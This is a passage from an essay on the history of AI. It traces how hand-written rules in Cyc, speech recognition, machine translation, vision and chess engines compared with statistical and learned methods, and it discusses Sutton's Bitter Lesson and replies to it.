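Facts also change over time. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem, which is how a program that reasons in logic can work out what an action leaves *unchanged* without a separate statement for every case.

Suppose Ann carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen to her desk, and a program has the rule that a carried object ends up where the carrier goes. The program can conclude that the cup is now at the desk, but not that the kitchen light is still on or that the cup is still white. A person takes both for granted, but a logical program can't conclude either without a premise. With 1,000 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, a programmer might have to write nearly a million statements that a particular action doesn't affect a particular property.

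The usual remedy for the frame problem is to assume that every fact persists unless a rule changes it. But if someone carries a cup of coffee out of the kitchen, the system will still place the coffee in the kitchen unless somebody has also written a rule that a cup's contents move with it. Logicians had good formal solutions to the frame problem by the 1990s, but people still had to specify which events change which facts.

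Lenat and Marcus describe a subtler kind of default, in which confidence fades with time. If you own a house today, you probably still will in three years, though a divorce makes this less likely. But any default about persistence depends on knowing which properties it covers. An early version of Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze in any state, but nobody had thought to add one that a statue needs to keep its shape.

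### Over a thousand ways to reason

The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat at first seemed to think the main problem was searching for correct inferences. That search remained a serious problem because CycL can express nested statements, such as what Ukraine hopes the U.S. believes about Putin's plans, and a general procedure for reasoning in such a rich logic is extremely slow.

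The Cyc team therefore kept each fact in CycL and stored extra copies in forms that suited faster, specialised reasoners. One of these works out chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States" in advance, so that Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off around the early 2010s, and Cyc ran slightly faster.

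This was good engineering, but it brought back the old problem of extracting knowledge from experts, who now had to supply shortcuts as well as facts. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The answer often became another hand-written reasoner.

### Forecasts and results

Liu collected Cyc's published figures and Lenat's predictions from four decades of papers, talks and interviews. An assertion is a single fact or rule.

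| Year | Assertions | Effort and cost | Lenat's forecast or claim at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Work just beginning | 150 person-years planned | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
| 1991 | About 1 million | | Reading overtakes hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new version of CycL | 100 person-years for the re-entry | Cyc learns by reading and discovery within ten years |
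| 2001 | 1.5 million | $60 million by 2002 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | | The pump is 95% primed |
| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | |

In *CYC-O*, a 1994 interview, WIRED asked Lenat whether Cyc would recognise an allusion to Theseus in the labyrinth. He answered, "In 1997, yes. Today, no." He admitted that his estimate of the rules needed for common sense had risen from 1 million to 4 million, and said Cyc would need another 20 to 40 million things over the next decade.

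The counts are hard to compare. An early estimate was about 80 minutes to write and test one rule, but 2,000 person-years is roughly 4 million working hours, or about eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Better tools explain part of the difference, and many later assertions were probably simpler.

Cyc was big enough by 2015, having passed the 10 million mark, but reading still hadn't replaced hand-coding as the main way to add knowledge. That failure matters more than the missed dates. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. Yet in 2023 he and Marcus wrote that people still checked each new rule by hand.

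The obstacle was translating English into CycL. By the early 2000s Cyc could turn CycL into stiff but readable English, which needs little more than templates. The reverse requires working out what each word and pronoun refers to, and that takes common sense. Lenat had expected that hand-written knowledge would eventually give Cyc enough common sense to do this. In 2006, Cycorp, the company he had formed to continue the project, reported that about half of the CycL sentences its system produced were correct.

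### What outsiders could check

Cyc has no published score on any standard public benchmark, as far as Liu could find. Lenat often cited pronoun puzzles, like the one about the horse and the barn, as proof of real understanding, but Cyc seems to have no score on those either. In 2015 Marcus, later Lenat's co-author, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some organisations had done private ones.

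Cycorp's list of publications is fairly long, but Liu found that most of the papers were about getting knowledge into Cyc. Only two applications have detailed public accounts. One was a database of terrorists and attacks for the US government. The other, at the Cleveland Clinic, let doctors search patient records with requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is a heart operation).

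The clinic project provides the best evidence in Cyc's favour. Lenat said in 2019 that it had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the knowledge base. If so, general knowledge carried over to a new field, which MYCIN's rules could not have done. But this was Lenat's own figure, and he gave no comparison with a system built for the clinic alone. A former employee quoted by Liu suspected that some clients would have done better with purpose-built systems. The comment was anonymous, but it fits Cycorp's description of itself to a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers as "the last surviving large expert system company."

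### Too little effort, too much secrecy or the wrong method

Lenat's defenders can argue that the experiment was never finished. He once said that Cyc would need 100 million assertions to reason like a person, and at its historical rate of growth it would reach that number in about 2032. Its total cost of $200 million is also small compared with what companies now spend on language models. But Cycorp couldn't simply have hired more people. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done overall, because their work became less coherent. The number of facts predicted to trigger take-off also rose from 10 million to 100 million, which makes the theory hard to test.

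Secrecy hurt Cyc's reputation. Cycorp never released the full system, and in about 2015 it took most of its documentation offline, so outsiders had little chance to correct errors or find uses that the company had missed. From 2001 to 2017 they could use OpenCyc, a free subset, but few built anything with it. This is weak evidence against Cyc, since OpenCyc left out most of Cyc's knowledge. Still, secrecy can't explain why Cycorp's own staff, who had access to the full system, didn't get Cyc to learn by reading.

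There is stronger evidence that the method was at fault. Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey doesn't translate into logic. The software company ABBYY spent over $80 million on a similar attempt to represent meaning explicitly for machine translation, and found by the early 2010s that it couldn't compete with Google's statistical system. However, people wrote both knowledge bases by hand, so the two failures don't establish whether logic was the wrong form for common sense or people were too slow at writing it down.

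### Could language models learn from Cyc?

Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper proposed a way to automate most of the rule-writing. Lenat had long dismissed neural networks as a search for a "free lunch", and in 2021 Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* still promoted hand-written rules as an alternative to machine learning. By 2023, he and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wanted to combine the two approaches.

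They argued that language models produce text that is plausible but not reliably true. ChatGPT had invented a journal article, and it had stated that Romeo kills himself, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. They thought this was partly because the most basic facts seldom appear in text. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that people believe cats can breathe. They suggested that Cyc could generate millions or billions of such statements for models to train on. It could also look for arguments against a model's answers and supply explanations that a user could check step by step.

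In return, language models would translate English into CycL. Cyc would repair each attempt and check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. To produce training data, Cyc would turn assertions it already stored into English, the model would translate them back, and Cyc would correct the model's translations by comparing them with the originals.

In an early trial, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. Its CycL looked right at first glance, but it left out "you" and represented the date as touching the object. They hoped that even garbled CycL would be easier for Cyc to interpret than English alone.

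Lenat had always held that translating English into CycL takes real understanding, and that neural networks have none. Liu points out that if networks could translate well, they would already have much of the common sense that Cyc was supposed to provide.

Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on the paper. In April 2025 Liu still saw no sign that Cyc was learning from text, and Cycorp had not answered an email asking about benchmarks. The case for the proposal has also weakened, because language models now easily handle questions like the one about Romeo, although they still make things up. Pairing a language model with a formal checker has worked far better in mathematics, where the checker can verify a proof. Cyc's rules hold only by default, so a model's statement that contradicts one may be either an error or a valid exception.

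## Speech, translation and images: when learning from examples beat writing rules

By the time ABBYY's hand-built translation system lost to Google's statistical one, much the same thing had already happened in speech recognition and was about to happen in image recognition. The methods that first beat hand-written rules in speech and translation were fairly simple statistics, based largely on counts of which words and sounds occur together. Neural networks replaced these methods later, from around 2010 in speech and in 2016 at Google Translate.

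### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (later DARPA), started a five-year programme to build computer systems that could understand spoken sentences. The systems were to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, a restricted grammar and many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, while misinterpreting fewer than 10% of sentences. Allen Newell chaired the study group that proposed this. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that the group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound to meaning.

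Recognisers needed the extra knowledge because speech is ambiguous at every level. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings", and so has four candidates for a three-word phrase, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings".

Their program, Hearsay-II, came from Carnegie Mellon University. It divided the work among independent modules, each like a very large production rule, with a condition for when to act and a procedure to carry out. One module proposed syllables, another proposed words that fitted the syllables, and another checked whether a run of words was grammatical. The modules posted their guesses, with credibility ratings, on a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler decided which guess to work on next. The scheduling mattered a great deal because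 the first pass over the sound found only about 75% of the spoken words and rated several wrong words above the typical right one. In one experiment, working on the most promising guesses first reduced the share of sentences with any wrong word from 48% to 29%.

Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student at the same university, did away with the committee. His program, Harpy, used the same grammar as Hearsay-II but did most of the reasoning in advance:

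1. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a small network of that word's possible pronunciations.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The result was a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computer time to produce.
4. When someone spoke, Harpy compared the sound with the network from left to right. At each step it kept every path that scored within a fixed margin of the best one and dropped the rest, a method called beam search.

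Harpy misinterpreted 5% of its test sentences and used 28 million computer instructions per second of speech. Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9% on the same task and used 85 million. Hearsay-II's official test had only 22 sentences, so one more mistake would have added almost five percentage points. Two systems from other organisations misinterpreted more than half of their sentences, but their grammars allowed many more words at each point.

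Erman and his co-authors, who had built the losing system, thought that Harpy won mainly because it was fast. Its speed let it consider unpromising paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. Quick test runs also helped its developers find more bugs. Erman and his co-authors worried that Harpy's network would become enormous with a richer language, but noted that memory and processing were getting cheaper.

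Harpy still relied on a grammar, pronunciations and sound rules that people had written. A third Carnegie Mellon system, Jim Baker's Dragon, went further by representing speech as a hidden Markov model. In this model, the speaker passes through states that the listener can't observe, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state has a certain probability of producing each possible piece of audible signal, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Training adjusts these probabilities to make a set of recordings as likely as possible.

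*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser of the programme. Erman and colleagues leave Dragon out of their final comparison and describe Harpy as the only system that clearly met the target. Jelinek may have been generous, since he led IBM's statistical speech group and later hired Baker, Dragon's creator. On the published scores for 1976, a simple system that searched a lot beat a complicated one that searched less. Hand-written rules therefore didn't lose to statistics that year, since both systems used them.

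### IBM's speech recognisers

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972 because, according to Jelinek, it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition looked like a problem that would use a lot of it.

Jelinek's group treated recognition as a guessing problem. Given a sound signal A, find the string of words W that makes this product as large as possible:

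P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone who meant to say W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Till Bob" and "tell Bob" might fit a recording equally well, but "tell Bob" is more common, so the recognizer outputs that.

The second factor seemed to require a grammar of English. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, told his colleagues he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences ("trigrams") in a large body of text. If "as soon" occurs 200 times and "as" follows it 190 times, the estimate is 190/200, or 0.95.

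This is a crude model of English, and it has an obvious flaw. People constantly say three-word sequences that never occurred in the text, and a probability of zero would stop the program from ever recognising them. IBM's solution was to mix the trigram frequency with the frequencies of the two-word sequence and of the single word. Suppose the three frequencies get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "soon as Bob" never occurs, but "Bob" follows "as" one time in 1,000 and makes up one word in 5,000 of the text, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00032. That is small but not zero. (The numbers are invented. IBM fitted the weights to data.)

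By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora that transcribed sentences from IBM's internal correspondence in close to real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words and train the system to their own voices.

The IBM group was "sure" that a grammatical approach would be better than trigrams, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of sentences with their structure marked up by hand. But using parts of speech to predict words didn't bring the improvement the group had hoped for. Some cleverer ways of grouping contexts did help, though Jelinek thought the gain wasn't worth the complexity, especially once the Internet supplied enormous amounts of text to count.

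Neural networks came into speech recognition gradually. For about thirty years, engineers had given recognisers a hand-designed summary of the sound's frequencies because it improved accuracy, even though it discarded information. Around 2010, deep networks began to replace the component that matched sounds to the states of the hidden Markov model, while the rest of the system stayed in place. Huang and colleagues report that researchers then went back to less processed descriptions of the sound, since the networks could find useful features by themselves. They attribute forty years of progress mainly to training data, computing power and the statistical framework that made use of them.

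### Translation as a search for the most probable sentence

In 1987 Jelinek's group began to apply the same formula to translation, with different letters. To translate a French sentence f, find the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

The formula treats the French sentence as if its writer had first thought of it in English and then translated it, so the program has to recover the English original. Bayes' theorem justifies this reversal, because the probability of e given f equals P(e) × P(f | e) divided by P(f), and P(f) is the same for every candidate. The language model, P(e), gives higher scores to good English, while the translation model, P(f | e), gives higher scores to sentences with the right meaning. The translation model need not handle English word order accurately because the language model does.

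Take "J'ai faim", which means "I am hungry" but is literally "I have hunger". With invented probabilities, three candidates compare like this:

| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 300 |
| I am hungry | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| I am angry | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 2 |

"I have hunger" is the best word-for-word match, but English speakers hardly ever say it. "I am angry" is common but has the wrong meaning. "I am hungry" gets the highest score, and nobody had to write a rule about how French expresses hunger. A real program can't score every possible English sentence, so it builds candidates a word or so at a time and keeps extending the most promising ones, much as Harpy did.

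The language model can be trained on English text alone, but the translation model needs examples of translation. IBM had an excellent supply, because the Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French. The records don't mark which sentences correspond, let alone which words, so the group paired the sentences using a statistical method based on their lengths. It matched the words using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the matches and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses.

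Two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", are enough to show how it works. The program starts by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. In the first pass, "la" could come from "the" or "house" in one pair and from "the" or "flower" in the other, so the program gives each possibility half a count. Across both pairs, "the" gets two half counts for "la" but only one each for "maison" and "fleur". Dividing each count by the total for its English word gives new probabilities, which the program uses to share out the counts again in the second pass.

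| | the → la | the → maison | house → la | house → maison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one pass | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After two passes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With further passes, the program comes to pair "the" with "la" and "house" with "maison". This is in effect a process of elimination, because if "la" translates "the", "maison" must translate another word.

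In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) ran this kind of procedure on 40,000 pairs of sentences, initially assuming that each of 9,000 French words was equally likely to translate any English word. "The" came out as "le" with a probability of 0.61 and "la" with 0.18, as any dictionary would suggest. But the most likely translation of "hear", at 0.992, was "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" A linguist writing rules for this material might have missed that. Outside parliament, "hear" usually means "entendre", so the result is useless there. Statistical systems could be brittle too, though the remedy was more varied text instead of more rules.

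The first results were poor. In a test on 73 short-vocabulary sentences, Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable, and 37% weren't grammatical English. The group had submitted its earliest results to a leading conference in 1988, and Jelinek reprints part of the rejection. The reviewer wrote that the idea dated from 1949, that experts had universally recognised it as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science." Brown and colleagues thought the idea had first failed for lack of fast computers and machine-readable text. Computers had since become about 100,000 times faster.

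By 1993 IBM's system, now called Candide, could compete with Systran, a commercial rule-based program that some people considered the best in the world. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports the scores from ARPA's evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fluency measures how well the English reads, and adequacy measures how much of the meaning survives.

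| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide (statistics) | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

So the statistical system wrote better English but lost more of the meaning, which is the more serious fault. It also relied on hand-written steps to translate names and numbers, reduce verbs to their infinitives, and rearrange phrases like "my aunt's pen" to resemble the French order. At best, after about five years of work, it had matched a mature commercial product. But Candide was closing the gap in meaning, and in IBM's own test the share of short sentences it translated correctly rose from 45% to 62% in a year.

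### Google Translate changes method twice

Google's translation service started in 2001 with a commercial system. Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) reports that the quality wasn't very good and hardly improved over the next few years. In 2003 some engineers decided to try the statistical approach and recruited the researcher Franz Och. His early system did well in a government evaluation but took 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later it could translate a sentence in less than a second.

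When Google released its Arabic system, Och (2006) explained in *Statistical machine translation live* how it differed from commercial rule-based systems, which required linguists to do a lot of work defining vocabularies and grammars. His team instead fed the computer billions of words of text, including existing human translations. Some of these came from the millions of books Google was scanning, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). By October 2007, Google had replaced Systran's rule-based software with its own statistical models.

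The cost of adding a language may have mattered as much as translation quality. Rules written for French are almost useless for Indonesian, so a company building a rule-based system has to hire new experts for each language. Google Research's *Doubling Up* describes how Google used the same core algorithms for every language and needed only translated text to add a new one. Google launched eleven languages in one week, taking the service from 23 languages to 34 and from 506 translation directions to 1,122.

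In September 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network. The old system translated the words and phrases of a sentence largely independently, while the new one read the whole sentence before producing the first word. Le and Schuster (2016) report in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that the network also required fewer design decisions by engineers and reduced errors by 55% to 85% on several major language pairs. These percentages seem to be the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the network closed. From Chinese to English, for example, the average rating rose from 3.69 to 4.26 out of 6, while human translations scored 4.64. The network still dropped words and mistranslated names and rare terms.

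These two changes help separate the question of whether a system is readable from the question of whether people wrote it by hand. The statistical systems were learned but still fairly readable. A procedure, rather than a linguist, had filled in IBM's table, but anyone could look up "hear", see 0.992 next to "bravo", and change it. So learning beat hand-written rules in translation before anyone gave up readable parts. Giving those up in 2016 brought another large gain in quality. A revival that keeps programs readable would have to match both gains.

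### Why rules over pixels fail

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a rule about individual numbers breaks easily. Suppose a program has to find a dark vertical stroke on white paper by checking one row of five pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white. A first rule might be "the third pixel is below 100 and the pixels on either side are above 150".

| What the camera sees | Pixel values | Does the rule find the stroke? |
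|---|---|---|
| The original stroke | 200, 200, 40, 200, 200 | Yes |
| The stroke one pixel to the right | 200, 200, 200, 40, 200 | No |
| The original stroke in half the light | 100, 100, 20, 100, 100 | No |

A better rule is "some pixel is less than half as bright as both its neighbours". This works in all three rows. But if the camera moves closer and the stroke becomes two pixels wide, the rule fails, because each dark pixel now has a dark neighbour. It also counts any crack in the paper as a stroke. Each repair handles one more kind of variation and can create new false alarms. A stroke is one of the simplest objects to recognise. Cats come in many colours and can curl up or sit half hidden behind a chair, and nobody can say which relations between pixel values all pictures of cats share.

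Researchers in computer vision knew this, and by the 2000s few of them wrote rules for whole objects. Instead, they designed features by hand. SIFT, one of the most successful, picks out distinctive spots in an image and records the directions in which brightness changes around each of them. It adjusts for the size and rotation of the pattern and for the overall strength of the light. A classifier then learned from examples which combinations of features indicated a cat.

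The 2012 ImageNet competition changed most researchers' minds. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and had to label new ones, with five guesses for each. The best entry using hand-designed features got 26.2% wrong, about the same as the previous year's winner. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that took in pixels and got 15.3% wrong. Their network had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

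The network could handle shifted objects partly because it was "convolutional", meaning that it applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. After learning to detect a pattern in one corner, it could detect that pattern in the others too. The three researchers also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and on copies with altered colours and brightness to imitate changes in the light. They used their knowledge of how cameras capture a scene, but didn't have to describe what a cat looks like.

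### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, gives the best-known general explanation of these results in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because the cost of computing falls exponentially. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning that uses far more computation. His examples include chess and Go as well as speech and vision.

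His second reason is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", as is the outside world they reflect. He therefore wants researchers to build in only methods for discovering this complexity, not their own discoveries.

The record of the 1970s speech competition is less clear-cut than Sutton's account, in which statistical methods won. Harpy, the official success, used hand-written knowledge, and the claim that Dragon was better rests on the opinion of people close to the project. The later history supports Sutton better. The hand-designed summaries of sound fit his pattern almost perfectly, since they helped for decades and then became unnecessary. IBM's linguistic improvements also mattered less and less as the amount of text grew.

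Beren's account from the first section explains the same pattern by the relative cost of human and machine work. Reaching a given level of performance takes a certain amount of work to fit the system to the world, and either people or machines can do it. On this view, GOFAI was a sensible choice in the 1980s, but even a perfect rule language would not have kept it competitive once computing became cheap.

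### The arithmetic of rare cases

A simple example helps explain why the work of writing rules never ends. Suppose a task contains a million kinds of case, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common kind then turns up half as often as the first, and the 100th turns up 1/100 as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.

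To find out how much the n most common kinds cover, add up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n and divide by the same sum for all million kinds, which is about 14.39. The sum for the first 1,000 is about 7.49, so they cover 52% of what actually comes up. If every kind of case needs its own rule, and each rule takes an expert one hour, the costs look like this:

| Rules written | Share of cases covered | Working time, at 2,000 hours a year |
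|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 2.5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 52% | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 68% | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 84% | 50 years |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 500 years |

Each tenfold increase in rules adds another 16 percentage points of coverage. The first six months of work cover more than half of all cases, which is enough for an excellent demonstration and probably helps attract funding. The last 16 points take 450 years. A program with 84% coverage will also often fail on tasks that combine many cases. If a sentence contains ten independent points that each need a rule, the chance that the program has all ten rules is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 17%.

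Real languages have tails like this. In the text IBM used for Candide, 54 million of the about 75 million different three-word sequences, or 71%, occurred exactly once. Cyc's builders also kept extending their forecasts, although its problems went beyond the number of facts.

As Beren points out, a neural network also needs far more examples and computation for each further improvement. But computation gets cheaper over time. Huang and colleagues give the traditional version of Moore's law, in which the computation available for a given price doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about three and a half to five years. A team training a network on a fixed budget could then gain its next 16 points by waiting, provided it also had the data, while a team of rule-writers with the same budget would be hiring the same number of people as before.

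The model underestimates rules in one respect, because a good general rule covers many kinds of case. R1's rule count fell by a third when its developers cleaned it up. But the model also assumes that the millionth rule takes no more work to add than the first, and XCON's maintainers found that rules interfere with each other more as their number grows. A network has an advantage here because training adjusts all its weights together against the same examples, which resolves many of the conflicts that XCON's staff had to track down by reading.

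If machines write the rules (discussed in a later section), the working time in the table will cost less as computing gets cheaper. But a program that covered a million kinds of cases might be too large for anyone to read.

### Brooks's reply, and how far the lesson reaches

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that learning had moved the human effort somewhere less visible rather than removing it. People designed the convolutional structure that lets a network find an object anywhere in the picture, and they choose a suitable network for each new problem. They also label the training images, which in his view builds in knowledge as much as writing a rule would. He also thought that networks still lacked some knowledge. One network classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver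 would do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network couldn't reliably work out an object's true colour from pixels.

Brooks is right about where the effort went, and the 2012 ImageNet winner is a good example, but that effort differs from writing rules. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat, whereas experts have failed to write a rule for recognising cats. Labelling gets around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because labellers don't need to know how they recognise what they see. People also design a convolutional network once for all objects, not once per object.

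Some of the built-in knowledge has also turned out to be optional. Brooks expected a network to need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that the vision transformer, a network with much less of this knowledge built in, could match the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million images. This reduced the human design required, but took over 200 times as many images as the 2012 winner had.

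His other objection was about money and energy. Moore's law was slowing down, training already required budgets that only large companies had, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. The energy argument is still good for small robots. But the objection was wrong as a forecast about AI in general, because companies have since spent vastly more on training and bought chips designed for it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, had expected higher spending and specialized chips to keep the essay's lesson true for decades, even as Moore's law faded.

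The lesson also depends on the available hardware and data. The statistical approach to translation was as good an idea in 1949 as in 1990, but in 1949 there was too little of either for it to work. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which gives little help to someone choosing a method now. Until enough computing power is available, the best system is often a mixture of hand-written rules and learned statistics, as Candide was.

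Built-in knowledge is still valuable in some fields. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless on some problems in particle physics but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express mathematically. That fits the cases here well. Physicists can write down a symmetry in one exact line that has no exceptions, but nobody has a comparable rule for recognizing cats or writing idiomatic French.

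An essay from August 2025, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, adds that learning needs plentiful data and a measurable goal. Sutton's examples all have both. A game has a winner, for instance, and a transcript can be checked against the recording. Many companies can't define good work and keep few records of how their staff do it. This seriously limits learning, but it gives little advantage to hand-written rules, because people who can't say what they want will struggle to write rules for it too. The exception is where an organisation makes the rules itself, as a bank does for its loans.

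The essay also argues that small, specialised systems can beat large general ones. Its examples are a chess program and a network with only 27 million weights that scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles, ahead of some much larger language models. That score is now weak evidence that specialised systems are more capable, because general models have since scored far higher. The argument is stronger on cost, since someone who needs to solve only one kind of problem may not want to pay for a general model.

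Nielsen's simplest objection is that Sutton considers only problems that people call AI. Nobody trains a network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system. The rules of arithmetic fit on a page and don't have many rare exceptions, so a programmer can write them all down correctly.

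## Chess engines: the search stayed explicit and the judgement became learned

The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has an exact rule for how good a position is. A chess engine (a program that chooses moves) has to search through possible continuations and then judge the positions they lead to. Programmers wrote both parts by hand for about half a century, and this worked better than hand-coding did in speech, translation or vision. Neural networks replaced the hand-written judging in the leading engines between 2017 and 2023, but the strongest engine still uses a search procedure that people wrote.

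### How a classical engine chooses a move

The possible continuations of a game form a tree, in which each legal move leads to a new position with its own legal moves. An engine can't follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, called leaves. Scores are measured in pawns, and positive scores are good for the engine.

Minimax works backwards from the leaves of the search tree. Each position takes the value of the continuation that is best for the engine if the engine is to move, or worst for the engine if the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will find it.

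Most of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the engine has established that move A is worth +0.3, and the first reply it examines to move B wins a bishop for the opponent, for a score of −3. Move B is worth −3 at most, so the engine can reject it without looking at any other reply. Alpha-beta pruning does this throughout the tree and gets the same result as plain minimax. It tracks the score the engine can already guarantee (alpha) and the score the opponent can hold it to (beta), and drops any branch whose score can't fall between them.

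With 35 legal moves in each position and a depth of six (three moves by each side), the full tree has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, leaves. Refuting a bad move takes only one good reply, so an engine that always searches the best move first needs to examine only 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 leaves. In the worst order, pruning saves nothing. Engines therefore do a lot of work to estimate which moves to try first, for example by running a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one.

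A classical evaluation function scores the leaves with a weighted sum, much like the spam filter in the first section, except that experts choose the features. With invented numbers, a position might come out like this:

| Feature (White's count minus Black's) | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Squares the pieces can move to | +4 | 0.05 | +0.2 |
| Doubled pawns | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
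| Gaps in the pawns sheltering the king | +2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | +0.2 |

A hand-coded evaluation function might give White credit for an extra pawn, then subtract most of it because White's king is exposed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the function used in Stockfish, a free, open-source engine developed by volunteers. It had separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame, along with terms for trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and much else.

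The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, the sum puts White a pawn ahead, but White is about to lose the queen. So the engine plays out the captures before it calculates the sum.

Strong engines also take shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta, can change the result of the search. One is to search as if a player could pass. If that player's position is still excellent after the opponent's free move, the engine assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching there. This assumption fails in the rare positions, mostly endgames, where every legal move makes the player's position worse.

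IBM's Deep Blue had the same basic design when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and 480 special-purpose chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. Sutton counts the match as an example of the bitter lesson because Deep Blue relied on massive search, though it also contained plenty of human chess knowledge.

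### Stockfish before 2020

Stockfish is probably the best case for hand-coding. It first appeared in 2008 and had no neural network until 2020. *Constructability*, a proposal by Segerie and Gédéon for building AI out of readable code, reports that Stockfish stayed at about 14,000 lines from version 1.0 to version 10, while its rating rose from 2748 to 3528. By contrast, XCON's rule base grew more than twentyfold in about a decade, though XCON had to keep up with new products and the rules of chess don't change.

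The ratings are on the Elo scale. A player who is D points stronger should on average score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

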